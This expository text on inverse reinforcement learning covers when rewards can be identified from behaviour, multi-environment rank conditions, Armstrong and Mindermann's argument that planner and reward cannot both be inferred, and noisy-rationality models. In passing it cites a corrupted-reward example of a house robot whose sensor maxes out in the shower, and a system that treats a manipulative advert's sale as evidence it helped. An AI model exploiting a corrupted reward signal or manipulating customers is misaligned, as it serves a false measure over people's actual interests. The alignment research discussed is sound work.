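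Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the others were worth nothing. With a single maze, the best of a large set of standard methods misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. With 25 mazes, each chosen to eliminate as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible, the largest error fell to about 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random selection methods. The simulated agents were perfectly optimal, so these figures show what good experiments can achieve when the behavioural model is right.

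A constant reward survives every one of these experiments. Amin and Singh therefore require their algorithm to succeed only if the true reward isn't constant, and even unlimited experiments can't refute strict optimality unless the analyst excludes indifference beforehand. (Nor can any environment distinguish a demonstrator that maximises a reward from one that minimises the same reward with its sign reversed.)

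### Two environments under soft optimality

A softly optimal demonstrator needs to be observed in fewer environments, because the frequencies of its choices carry more information about the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that observing it in two environments with sufficiently different transition laws, or under two different discount factors, identifies the reward up to a constant.

The rewired rooms show why. Any reward that fits either the original rooms or the rewired ones differs from the true reward by potential shaping in that environment. A reward that fits both must therefore differ from the true one by an amount that counts as shaping in both. The buttons in room B work the same way in both environments, so the potentials, a in room A and b in room B, must also be the same in both. Pressing "stay" in A then adds 0.5a − a to the reward in the original rooms and 0.5b − a in the rewired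 ones. These amounts are equal only if a = b, and equal potentials just add a constant to every reward.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the theorem into a condition that an analyst can check on a computer. For each action, write the matrices I − γ₁P₁ and I − γ₂P₂ side by side, where P₁ and P₂ are the action's transition matrices in the two environments. Then stack the results for all the actions. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank

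2n − 1

The matrix has 2n columns, one for each state's potential in each environment. The required rank is 2n − 1 because behaviour can't reveal a constant added to the reward. The condition doesn't involve the demonstrator's choices, so an experimenter can use it to choose environments before collecting any data. It seems easy to satisfy when environments vary freely. Rolland and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and all of the pairs satisfied it.

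Observing the demonstrator in any number of environments can't fully identify the reward if the state includes something the demonstrator can't influence, such as the weather. Suppose a farmer enjoys sunny days. Sunshine adds the same expected amount to the value of every plan, because no plan changes the weather, and this remains true in a sunnier region. The farmer's choices can therefore show how the value of irrigation depends on the weather, but not whether the farmer likes sunshine for its own sake. Economic models include many such variables, and Rolland and colleagues give customer demand and stock market fluctuations as examples.

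### Why passing the rank condition isn't enough

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that two environments can pass the rank condition and still be nearly useless for inferring the reward from finite data. In its example, the demonstrator gets a reward of 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other. In the first environment, actions don't affect which state comes next, so the demonstrator picks them at random. In the second, their only effect is that one action in the unrewarded state raises the chance of staying there by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero, but when β is small, the second environment is almost as uninformative as the first.

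Suppose the analyst infers the exact opposite of the true reward. This reversed reward fits the first environment perfectly. In the second, with β = 0.01 and their discount factor of 0.9, the demonstrator would take the slightly worse action about 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% under the reversed one. The analyst would need to observe tens of thousands of choices in that state to tell the two rewards apart reliably. But the error has a large effect in a new environment where the demonstrator can choose to stay in the rewarded state. A soft-optimal demonstrator leaves that state about 34% of the time under the true reward and 64% under the reversed one.

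Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with principal angles, which measure how far apart the two environments' sets of shaping terms are. The smallest angle is always zero because both sets contain the constants, so their guarantee depends on the second smallest. If that angle is large enough, a reward that nearly fits both demonstrators leads to nearly optimal behaviour under any transition law. They also prove a weaker guarantee for a single environment, where the inferred reward carries over to small changes in the transition law. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), diverse environments help to identify the reward, while similarity between environments makes a reward learned in one safe to use in the other.

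### Predictions that can fail

Once the analyst has enough environments to identify the reward, any further behaviour is a test. The two-room experiment already includes one such test. The reward has four entries, which leaves three unknowns once the constant is set aside, and each of the two environments provides two independent choice frequencies. That is one more frequency than there are unknowns, so there is one prediction to check. This is why Cao and colleagues state in their theorem that either the two policies identify the reward up to a constant or no reward is consistent with both.

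Write Δ for the change in the logarithm of a button's frequency after the rewiring. With γ = 0.5, some reward fits both environments only if

Δ(A, stay) + Δ(A, move) − 5Δ(B, stay) + 3Δ(B, move) = 0

Suppose the two frequencies in A are swapped, so that the demonstrator now presses "stay" 62% of the time. The first two terms cancel. In B, one button can become more frequent only if the other becomes less frequent, so the last two terms have the same sign and can't cancel. Both must be zero, and the demonstrator's behaviour in B must therefore stay the same. If it started pressing "stay" in B 80% of the time, no reward over rooms and buttons would explain its behaviour in both environments. Other discount factors change the 5 and the 3 but not this conclusion, and the noise level doesn't affect it either, provided the discount factor and noise level stay the same throughout.

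Larger problems give more predictions. With n states and k actions, two environments that pass the rank condition leave n(k − 2) + 1 predictions to test, and each further environment adds n(k − 1). For 18 states and five actions, the first two environments leave 55 predictions and a third adds 72. An analyst who also estimates other quantities from these environments, such as the discount factor, has fewer left to test. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) recounts Rust's proof that behaviour doesn't identify the discount factor without extra restrictions.

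As before, a failed prediction shows only that at least one assumption is false. The assumptions here are that the demonstrator is soft-optimal, that it has the same reward, noise level and discount factor in each environment, and that it knows how each environment works.

The reward must be assumed constant across environments, because otherwise the analyst can give each environment its own log-probability reward and fit everything perfectly. The analyst must also decide in advance what counts as the same reward. If rewards belong to transitions, for instance, the rewiring creates two transitions in A that the demonstrator has never made before. Their rewards can take any value, so there is no longer a prediction about B. When the data come from different people, assuming a constant reward also means assuming that these people want the same things. Rolland and colleagues suggest following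 one demonstrator while its environment changes, which avoids that problem but requires the demonstrator to adapt to each change.

The program with no goal, which picks its buttons at random, passes this test too. If it presses "move" in A and "stay" in B 62% of the time whatever the buttons do, none of its frequencies change, so it satisfies the equation in this and every further environment. An analyst who assumed that the reward depends only on the room would rule it out after the first rewiring, because it would now head for B 38% of the time from A and 62% of the time from B. New environments therefore work much better in combination with the restrictions on the reward that make refutation possible in a single environment, and don't replace them.

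### Predictions that don't need the full reward

Economists usually infer rewards to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has hardly varied. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred consumers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate the effects of other rates. An analyst with no second environment to observe needs to know which predictions are the same for every reward that fits the data.

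Rewards that differ by shaping also give the same predictions when a known payment is added to them. Adding the same table of payments to both leaves the difference between them unchanged, so they produce the same new policy. If someone pays the two-room demonstrator an extra 1 for staying in A, the predicted frequency of moving from A falls from 62% to 31% under the rewards in all four columns. The analyst must know how much the payment is worth to the demonstrator in units of noise, which is an obstacle if the payment is in kroner.

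A percentage change is different because the analyst would need to know the original reward to calculate its size. If every reward in B doubles, the predicted chance that the demonstrator will move from A is 73% under the true reward and 5% under the shaped one. Changes to the transition law, such as the rewiring, can also lead to different predictions from rewards that previously gave the same ones. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) are among the economists who have studied which predictions stay the same whichever of these rewards is used. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) cites their work when warning that fixing an anchor action's payoff at zero is harmless in a model of one-off choices but not in a dynamic one.

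Predictions that don't depend on the choice of anchor still depend on the assumed noise. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) points out that the researcher uses the assumed noise distribution twice, first to estimate the payoffs and again to solve for behaviour after the change.

Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for when inferred rewards carry over to an environment with a different transition law. Every reward that fits the old environments gives the right policy in the new one if and only if observing a demonstrator there would not narrow down the reward any further. In a simulated grid where wind pushes the agent about, the reward is unidentifiable because the agent can't affect the wind, but observing demonstrators under four wind distributions was still enough to predict the optimal policy under any other. In a simulated model of a firm's investment decisions,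 two environments produced a rank of only 552 when identification required 799, but the condition still held for a third environment in which productivity was far more volatile.

Environments that meet this condition test the assumptions most strictly, because the analyst can't excuse a wrong prediction by choosing a different reward from the feasible set.

When other agents are part of the environment, a change in their behaviour works like a change in the transition law. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds to it, such as rangers who choose patrols and poachers who choose where to hunt. Watching poachers respond to one fixed patrol reveals only what each site is worth to them on average under that patrol. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games this isn't enough to choose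 a good patrol, even with unlimited observations. They instead keep changing the patrol so that the responses are informative, and the loss from using the inferred reward then shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds. In a simulated anti-poaching task, their method roughly matched or beat every alternative they tried. The results cover one-shot games in which the follower is soft-optimal and its reward is a weighted sum of known features.

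### When the demonstrator's beliefs are unknown too

These theorems all assume that the demonstrator knows how the new environment works. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, drop that assumption. They consider an AI system that maximises a known and observed utility. Its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where it was trained, but its beliefs about other environments are unknown.

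In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments whose outcomes also depend on the patient's blood pressure. It then has to treat patients who all take a second drug that improves their blood pressure. In the original data, 40% of patients had the improved level without the drug. Treatment 1 worked for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half, which gives treatment 1 a known advantage of 0.2 averaged over the whole population. Nobody has observed the other 60% at the improved level. The AI could consistently believe that treatment 1 would work for all of them and treatment 0 for none, or the reverse, or anything in between, so these patients could add anything from −0.6 to +0.6. The AI could therefore believe that treatment 1's overall advantage is anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Since that advantage could be positive or negative, an observer can't tell which treatment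 the AI will choose.

Bellot and colleagues derive a condition for when an observer can rule out at least one decision after an intervention of this kind. In the example, the observer can predict the choice if the known advantage exceeds the share of patients whom nobody has observed at the new level. If treatment 1 still worked for all the patients at the improved level and treatment 0 for half, those patients would have to make up more than two thirds of the population for the observer to predict the choice.

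An analyst doing IRL has a harder problem, because the utility is also unknown. Each reward that fits the demonstrator's past behaviour has its own range of possible beliefs, and the analyst can rule out a decision in the new environment only if it is suboptimal for every such reward under every belief in that reward's range.

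## When the demonstrator's rationality is itself unknown

Every theorem so far takes the behavioural model as given. But people make systematic mistakes, so an analyst studying them would like to infer how rational they are as well as what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that the analyst can't infer both from behaviour alone, even knowing everything the demonstrator would ever do.

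### Planners and rewards

They call the behavioural model a planner, and it includes all of the demonstrator's biases and bad habits. A demonstrator is then a planner-reward pair (p, R), which is compatible with the observed policy π if the planner turns R into π:

p(R) = π

In this setting, policies are deterministic and each state-action pair has a reward between −1 and 1. The analyst knows the environment and the whole policy, so more observation wouldn't help.

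Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p that makes the two compatible, meaning p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward. In the two-room world, if a demonstrator's planner always returns "move from A, stay in B", the demonstrator could like B, hate B or want nothing.

An analyst could try to handle this with probabilities. The chance of seeing the policy π, given a reward R, is

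P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over planners. The analyst has to supply P(p), the probability of each planner. Putting all of it on the optimal planner gives ordinary IRL. Spreading it evenly over every possible planner makes the observed policy equally likely under every reward, so the behaviour is no evidence about the reward at all.

### How badly a machine could do

The regret of a machine that acts on the inferred reward is how far it falls short of the best policy, measured by the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on this regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines whose reward signal may be wrong in unknown ways. In one of its examples, standing in the shower short-circuits a house robot's reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. If any kind of error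 is possible, the robot can't tell whether the false reading is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes.

The bound means that for any policy the machine follows, some reward function consistent with everything it has observed gives it at least half the largest possible regret. The proof pairs each reward with its negative. Under the reward R with the widest gap between the best and worst policies, the best is worth M and the worst is worth m. If the machine's policy is worth v under R, its regret is M − v. Under −R every value changes sign, so the best policy is worth −m, the machine's is worth −v, and its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of that.

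In the two rooms, with γ = 0.5, returns range from −2 to 2. The widest gap is 4, so every policy has a regret of at least 2 under some reward.

Everitt and colleagues say that their result isn't surprising, because allowing every possible error removes any connection between the observed reward and the true one. The bound here is unsurprising for a similar reason, since it applies to an analyst who will consider any planner, and no sensible analyst would. Researchers usually get around "no free lunch" theorems of this kind by preferring simpler hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, more surprisingly, that this preference doesn't help here.

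### Five explanations of the same behaviour

Each row of this table is a planner-reward pair that fits the demonstrator's behaviour of moving out of A and staying in B. The last column gives the behaviour a helper would aim for if it maximised the inferred reward on the demonstrator's behalf.

| Planner | Reward | Helper's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 for each step in B | Get to B and stay |
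| Indifferent: returns the observed policy for any reward | 0 everywhere | Anything |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for moving from A or staying in B, otherwise 0 | Copy the demonstrator |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for moving from A or staying in B, otherwise 0 | Get to A and stay |
| Anti-optimal: picks the worst possible plan | −1 for each step in B | Get to A and stay |

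Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. An indifferent demonstrator wants nothing, and a greedy one wants only to take the actions it takes. Neither ever makes a mistake by its own standards, so a helper couldn't improve on its choices, while an anti-greedy demonstrator makes a mistake at every step.

New data can contradict these three pairs. After the button swap in room A, pairs built from the original rooms wrongly predict that a demonstrator that likes B will keep pressing "move", as the log-probability reward did. The analyst can then rebuild the pairs from the longer record. If the analyst knows the complete policy, including what the demonstrator would do after every possible rewiring, new data will never contradict pairs built from it.

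The anti-optimal pair does not have to be rebuilt after the swap. It predicts "stay" because staying is now the quickest way into the room this demonstrator hates.

### Reversing both the planner and the reward

The anti-optimal pair is an example of a construction that works for any planner. Define −p as the planner that treats each reward as p would treat its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Applying it to the reversed reward gives

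−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

The two minus signs cancel in every environment, however irrational p is. If the original pair predicts that a person will take a wrong turn at a particular junction, the reversed pair does too. Observing the demonstrator in suitable new environments can remove the shaping ambiguity, but not this one.

Offering the demonstrator money to stay in A doesn't separate the two pairs either, unless the analyst already assumes that money is good for the demonstrator. A demonstrator that likes money should find A more attractive with the payment. The reversed demonstrator dislikes money, but it is as bad at avoiding money as it is at avoiding B, so it responds in exactly the same way. Asking the demonstrator what it wants has the same problem, because its answer is one more action that both pairs predict.

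For predicting behaviour, the original pair and the reversed pair are one theory in two notations, much as control engineers minimise costs where machine learning researchers maximise rewards. The pairs differ only when somebody uses the reward to decide what to do for the demonstrator. A helper using one reward would open the door to B, and a helper using the other would lock it.

A forum post, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, makes a related distinction between its "preference stance" and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. The purpose of the preference stance is to find out what people want so that someone can satisfy their preferences.

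### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

A standard way to make Occam's razor precise is to rank hypotheses by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces each one. One might hope that a sensible account of a person, with ordinary wants and a few familiar biases, would have a shorter program than the contrived alternatives.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the degenerate pairs are always close in length to the shortest compatible pair. Any program for a compatible pair can be turned into a program for the policy by adding very little code, which runs the planner on the reward. So no program for a compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Adding a few lines to that shortest program is also enough to build any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent pair, those lines define a planner that returns the policy whatever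 the reward, and set the reward to zero. Reversing a pair only requires adding two minus signs.

The length of "a few lines" depends on the programming language. The argument fails in a language designed so that the right pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair takes an enormous program. Changing languages alters program lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. There is no accepted definition of a reasonable language, so Armstrong and Mindermann first state their results for "reasonable" languages without defining the term, and call these versions "semi-formal". To make them precise, they then count a language as reasonable if building the degenerate and reversed pairs adds at most c bits, for some c that seems intuitively small. The results follow almost immediately from that definition, so the argument depends on whether ordinary programming languages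 meet it, which they probably do because they all have loops and minus signs.

A bigger gap is that a pair can be close to the shortest and still be longer than the right pair. Suppose a robot always takes the shortest route to one square in a maze with a million junctions. The shortest program for its policy is probably "find the shortest route to that square", which already consists of a planner and a reward. The indifferent pair needs that program plus an instruction to ignore the reward, so it is slightly longer. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, as is usually assumed, a difference of only ten bits would favour the right pair by about a thousand to one.

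The conclusion that Occam's razor picks the wrong pair for people also depends on the right pair not being close to the shortest way of generating human behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this, and their arguments are mostly qualitative. They argue that a realistic planner has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. They cite an experiment by Ariely and colleagues in which digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and haven't found one.

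Neither argument is strong. Human behaviour is complicated too, so a complicated pair could still be the shortest way to produce it, and a long search can fail for other reasons.

Their evidence about disagreement is better. Miller (1984) found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky (1974) found that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the same behaviour is consistent with several sensible judgements about what counts as a mistake, choosing among them requires information beyond the behaviour.

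Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, gives an example of someone who bids for chocolate after hearing an announcer mention a random number. Their bids drift towards that number, which could be a bias, or they could enjoy naming numbers they have just heard. They also bid more for milk chocolate, which the announcer describes as sweet, than for dark, which he calls sour. They could prefer milk chocolate, or they could prefer dark but respond to the pleasant word "sweet", either because of a bias or because the description makes the chocolate more enjoyable. Two explanations for the drift and three for the higher milk chocolate bids make six combinations of preferences and biases with identical bids.

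An obvious next experiment is to let the bidder choose the number. A bidder who enjoys naming nearby numbers should choose a low one and pay less, while a biased bidder who knows about the bias should choose their true valuation. Armstrong replies that this reasoning assumes people want money and can recognise the bias. Without such assumptions, an analyst can add another reward for naming one's true valuation when asked. He expects models of people as fully rational to remain simpler than realistic ones as the data grow, but this expectation, like the conjecture, is unproven.

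The argument doesn't undermine physics, even though any history of the universe fits a theory in which the initial conditions contain the whole history and the laws do nothing. Physicists can set up new initial conditions and see whether the laws still hold, so a bad division between laws and initial conditions makes bad predictions. This kind of test can't rule out the reversed pair, because that pair makes the same predictions as the original.

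### Other measures of simplicity

Program length may be the wrong measure, because a short program that runs a long search might be a poor model of a brain that has to act in real time. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting running time as well. The indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy pair seems slower, because the planner has to check the reward of every action and each check runs the whole policy again. However, if the planner can read the reward's program, it can detect this repetition and run the policy only once.

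Limiting the complexity of only the planner, or only the reward, doesn't work either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an analyst could still meet that requirement by using the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest, choosing the states so that the planner and reward had similar complexity.

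None of these measures excludes the reversed pair, since two minus signs add almost nothing to a program's length or running time. A simplicity rule could still choose between the two pairs by counting the minus signs. But a program that stores penalties and picks the smallest is as short as one that stores rewards and picks the largest, so its choice might depend only on how someone wrote the program.

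### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an analyst needs normative assumptions, which observation can't supply. People evidently have such assumptions, because they often agree about what someone wants and when someone has made a mistake. The theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so this agreement must come from shared assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity.

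A machine's assumptions about how rational people are can change what it infers they want. Suppose a company's system shows someone a manipulative advert and they buy the product. A rational customer who wanted the product would buy it, but so would a customer who didn't want it and whose judgement the advert overrode. A system that assumes the customer was rational will conclude that the advert helped them.

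The paper doesn't say how many normative assumptions are necessary. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes Armstrong's later research agenda, in which people build in the assumptions and definitions and the machine does most of the inference.

### Assuming that people are nearly rational

Many IRL researchers would answer that nobody seriously thinks people are anti-rational, so the analyst should assume that people do roughly what is good for them. This assumption is reasonable and excludes the anti-optimal and anti-greedy planners, but it is normative, because no behaviour could support it over the reversed alternative. The analyst still needs a restriction on rewards to exclude the reward of 1 for whatever the demonstrator does.

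Assuming that people are nearly rational also gives wrong answers when they make the same mistake repeatedly. An analyst who assumed this would conclude that the chocolate bidder enjoys naming nearby numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues in which repeated mistakes misled methods that assumed noisy rationality.

Christiano had raised this difficulty in a 2015 post on what he called the easy goal inference problem. The analyst gets unlimited computing power and a table showing what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations, and has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He thought the problem was wide open even then. In narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, people are nearly rational and a simple model of their errors is good enough. He doubted that this would hold for designing a city or running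 a company.

He explains that a machine can match an expert by copying everything the expert does, including the mistakes, but to do better it needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. He therefore calls the error model "the main affair". Collecting more data to improve predictions doesn't identify the mistakes, because a perfect prediction of a person's behaviour includes them.

The analyst could instead try to learn the planner from data. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties.

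Another version of the reply treats biases as the best use of a limited brain, perhaps in the environments in which humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that an analyst could in principle use this to infer which planners are likely, but they think it would be extremely difficult in practice. They also reject its assumption that people's goals are roughly those of evolution. Christiano likewise suggests that the most principled answer to what the brain optimises is probably something like reproductive success, which isn't what people building a helpful machine want to know.

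### Looking inside the demonstrator

Two programs can behave identically but work differently, so perhaps the analyst should examine the program. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only with four tens, which is unlikely from the cards alone. But he has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he probably does.

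One version of her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Both versions call in this hand, but each version's goal seems clear from its code.

It does so only if the variable called "chance of winning" really represents Alice's chance of winning. A later forum post, *Learning human preferences*, separates three levels of access to a system. Black-box access shows what the system does in any situation, white-box access also shows its algorithm, and structured white-box access adds labels for which parts are beliefs, preferences and so on. Even a complete description of a brain would lack those labels, and an analyst could attach them in many ways. They could swap "beliefs" and "preferences", or put nearly everything under "action selection" and leave "preferences" as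 an empty channel. The empty-channel labelling, which is nearly the same as the indifferent planner, would be chosen on grounds of simplicity, because it takes less code to describe when the analyst needn't specify where the modules begin and end.

To narrow the choice, the post suggests assumptions about preferences, for example that they change much more slowly than beliefs. Measurements inside the demonstrator can then show whether the inferred preferences fit the assumption, a check that black-box data could never provide for the reversed pair. But an analyst still has to supply the assumption.

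In the comments, one reader objects that preferences may be something onlookers compute about the system rather than a component of it. Another uses ice hockey to make a stronger case for the simplicity approach. When the teams switch ends for the second period, an observer who has described each team's aims separately from its tactics can explain the change very briefly. If separating preferences from the rest shortens the description this much, a machine looking for short descriptions might find that separation on its own. The author thinks this is possible and worth investigating empirically.

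### Borrowing human judgement

An analyst could also use assumptions that people share. Another post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, describes the problem as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". People agree much better than chance on who is being irrational (most would say that being drunk impairs rationality, for example), so a machine that started from those judgements could exclude most of the strange pairs.

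However, the agreement may just reflect a common origin. *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* argues that the way humans judge motives is a product of evolution, and that it can fail badly for non-humans and sometimes fails for humans. The post suggests that if people met an alien species, each side would misjudge the other's motives however much information it had. This is a minor problem for someone building a machine to help people, who presumably want it to judge them roughly as they judge each other. It is more serious for someone inferring the goals of an animal or an artificial system, because there is no obvious reason to rely on shared human assumptions in those cases.

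De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that human values have a rational structure, which would let a machine infer some values from other values as well as from behaviour. His main concern is that people care about far more than their actions can demonstrate. If he is right about the structure, a few well-chosen normative assumptions could support many inferences about what people value. But the claim that values are rationally structured is itself an assumption about the planner and the reward, and the reversed pair has an equally orderly structure.

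*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the more basic assumption that human rationality consists in maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and argues that preferences don't capture the full content of human values. Christiano had similarly suspected that progress in cognitive science might show that the question of what a person is imperfectly optimising isn't well defined. If so, there may be no single correct planner-reward pair for a person, and different normative assumptions could produce different, equally defensible answers.

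## Noisy and bounded rationality models, and the cost of getting them wrong

Most analysts deal with the unknown planner by choosing one in advance. They assume that people mostly do what is good for them and treat the rest as noise. Suppose the rat at the fork turns right 95 times in 100 and left the other five. Without noise in the model, a single left turn has probability zero under any reward that favours the right arm, so it rules out all of those rewards. A strictly optimal rat that takes both arms must find them equally good, so the analyst has to conclude that three pellets are worth exactly 1.52 times as much as one. The analyst would reach the same conclusion about a rat that turned left half the time.

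Under Boltzmann rationality the left turns are mistakes, and their rarity carries information:

β [Q(right) − Q(left)] = log(95/5) ≈ 2.94

The right arm is now better than the left, and the analyst can tell by how much, but only in units of noise.

### Noise level and reward scale

The left side of that equation is a product, so tripling every reward and dividing β by three leaves the rat's behaviour as it was. To see why soft optimality has the same ambiguity, multiply the equation for the soft action values by any positive number c:

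cQₛ(s, a) = cR(s, a) + γ E[ cα log Σ exp(cQₛ(s′, a′)/cα) ]

The soft values for the reward cR and the noise level cα are cQₛ. The policy depends only on the ratio of the soft values to the noise level, so c cancels.

Even if the value of one pellet is fixed at 1, the rat's choices imply that three pellets are worth 3.02 with β = 3 and 6.01 with β = 1. To measure β, the analyst needs a choice where the difference in reward is already known. At a second fork with one pellet on the left and nothing on the right, the log-odds of going left equal β. If the rat takes that pellet 95% of the time, β is 2.94 and three pellets are worth 3.05. This assumes that the rat is equally careless at both forks, which may be false if longer corridors confuse it.

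Comparisons between people have the same weakness. If Ann picks tea over coffee 95% of the time and Ben 75%, Ann may like tea more than Ben does, or she may just make fewer slips.

### What a left turn means

A helper who controls the maze has to decide how to respond to the rat's five left turns. If the rat was making errors, the helper should block the left arm. If it enjoys variety, the helper should keep both arms open. A third possibility is that the left pellet smelled fresher on those five days, in which case the rat chose correctly and the analyst failed to record the smell.

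Better records can sometimes separate these explanations. If an unrecorded factor caused the left turns, recording it should make them predictable. A factor that lasts all afternoon would also make them come in runs, whereas independent slips wouldn't. Distinguishing error from a taste for variety is harder, because no extra detail about the maze would predict either. Economists offer another explanation, rational inattention, in which people make fewer errors when paying attention is worth more.

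### Testing a noise model

If rewards are free, some reward fits any set of choice frequencies in a single environment. A softmax model, where probabilities are proportional to exponentiated values, does restrict how frequencies change when the options change. For two actions a and b,

π(a | s) / π(b | s) = exp(β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)])

No other action appears in this ratio, so adding or removing a third option can't change it unless doing so changes the value of a or b.

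In a standard example from economics, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The city then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its paint. Under softmax, the ratio of driving to taking the red bus must stay at one to one, and the two buses are equally likely because they are equally good, so each option gets a third. Most people would expect the commuter to keep driving half the time and split the other half between the buses. If that happens, no fixed reward lets softmax fit the commuter's choices both before and after the blue bus is added.

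Choices between pairs of options also test the softmax model. Suppose someone picks a over b 73% of the time and b over c 73% of the time, so the log-odds are about 1 in each case. Log-odds add up under softmax, so the person must pick a over c with log-odds of about 2, or about 88% of the time.

Removing options can also distinguish the two standard noisy models. Suppose a demonstrator chooses between a corridor leading to one exit and a corridor leading to a room with two exits, which it uses equally often once inside. Locking one of the room's exits should not change how a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses between the corridors, because the best exit in the room is as good as before. It should make a soft-optimal demonstrator choose the corridor to the room less often, lowering the log-odds of that choice by γ log 2. Neither prediction depends on the size of the rewards.

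An analyst can avoid failing these tests by letting the reward depend on which options are available, so that driving is worth more when there are two buses. The analyst can also weaken the assumptions about the noise. Economists can explain the commuter's choices by letting the noise in the two buses' values be correlated, and with weak enough assumptions, noise can explain any behaviour. For example, suppose that action a is worth 1 more than action b, and that the demonstrator picks whichever has the higher value after noise is added. If the noise favours b by 1.1 nine times in ten and favours a by 9.9 the tenth time, it averages zero, but the demonstrator takes the worse action 90% of the time.

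In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2008), Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok proved a general result of this kind for quantal response equilibria, in which every player in a game chooses noisily and allows for the noise in the other players' choices. Such an equilibrium can produce any pattern of choices in any one game unless the noise has a sufficiently specific form. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005), Goeree, Holt and Palfrey answered an earlier version of this argument by restricting the noise. They require a better action to be more likely than a worse one, and an action to become more likely when its value rises. These requirements exclude the demonstrator who errs 90% of the time.

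Their reply works because an experimenter sets the payoffs in a laboratory game. In IRL the rewards are unknown, so the analyst can choose rewards whose ranking matches the choice frequencies, and the same restrictions then rule out no pattern of choices in a single environment. To test a noise model, an IRL analyst has to keep the reward and the form of the noise fixed while changing the options or the environment.

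### Models of particular biases

Independent noise is the wrong description of a mistake that people make repeatedly. Skalse and Abate cite Orsini and colleagues (2021), who found differences between human data and data generated by the standard models. Several researchers have therefore modelled specific departures from optimality.

With hyperbolic discounting, a reward r that is d steps away is worth r/(1 + kd). Suppose k = 1, each block is one step, and someone is walking towards a doughnut shop with a café one block beyond it. Before discounting, a doughnut is worth 6 to them and a meal at the café is worth 10. Five blocks before the shop, the doughnut is worth 6/6 = 1 and the meal 10/7 = 1.43, so they head for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 6 and the meal 5, so they buy the doughnut.

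An analyst who assumes exponential discounting would infer that this person likes doughnuts better. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer preferences, discounting and beliefs together. They distinguish a naive walker, who doesn't foresee the change of mind, from a sophisticated one, who does and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Their approach also covers false beliefs. Someone who walks to a noodle bar, finds it closed and turns back to the café probably wanted noodles and didn't know about the closure.

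A model like this is easier to refute than free-form noise, because one value of k has to account for both the purchases and the detours. But it also gives the analyst more explanations to choose from for the same behavior. A person who takes the long way round may be avoiding temptation, or may dislike the street the shop is on.

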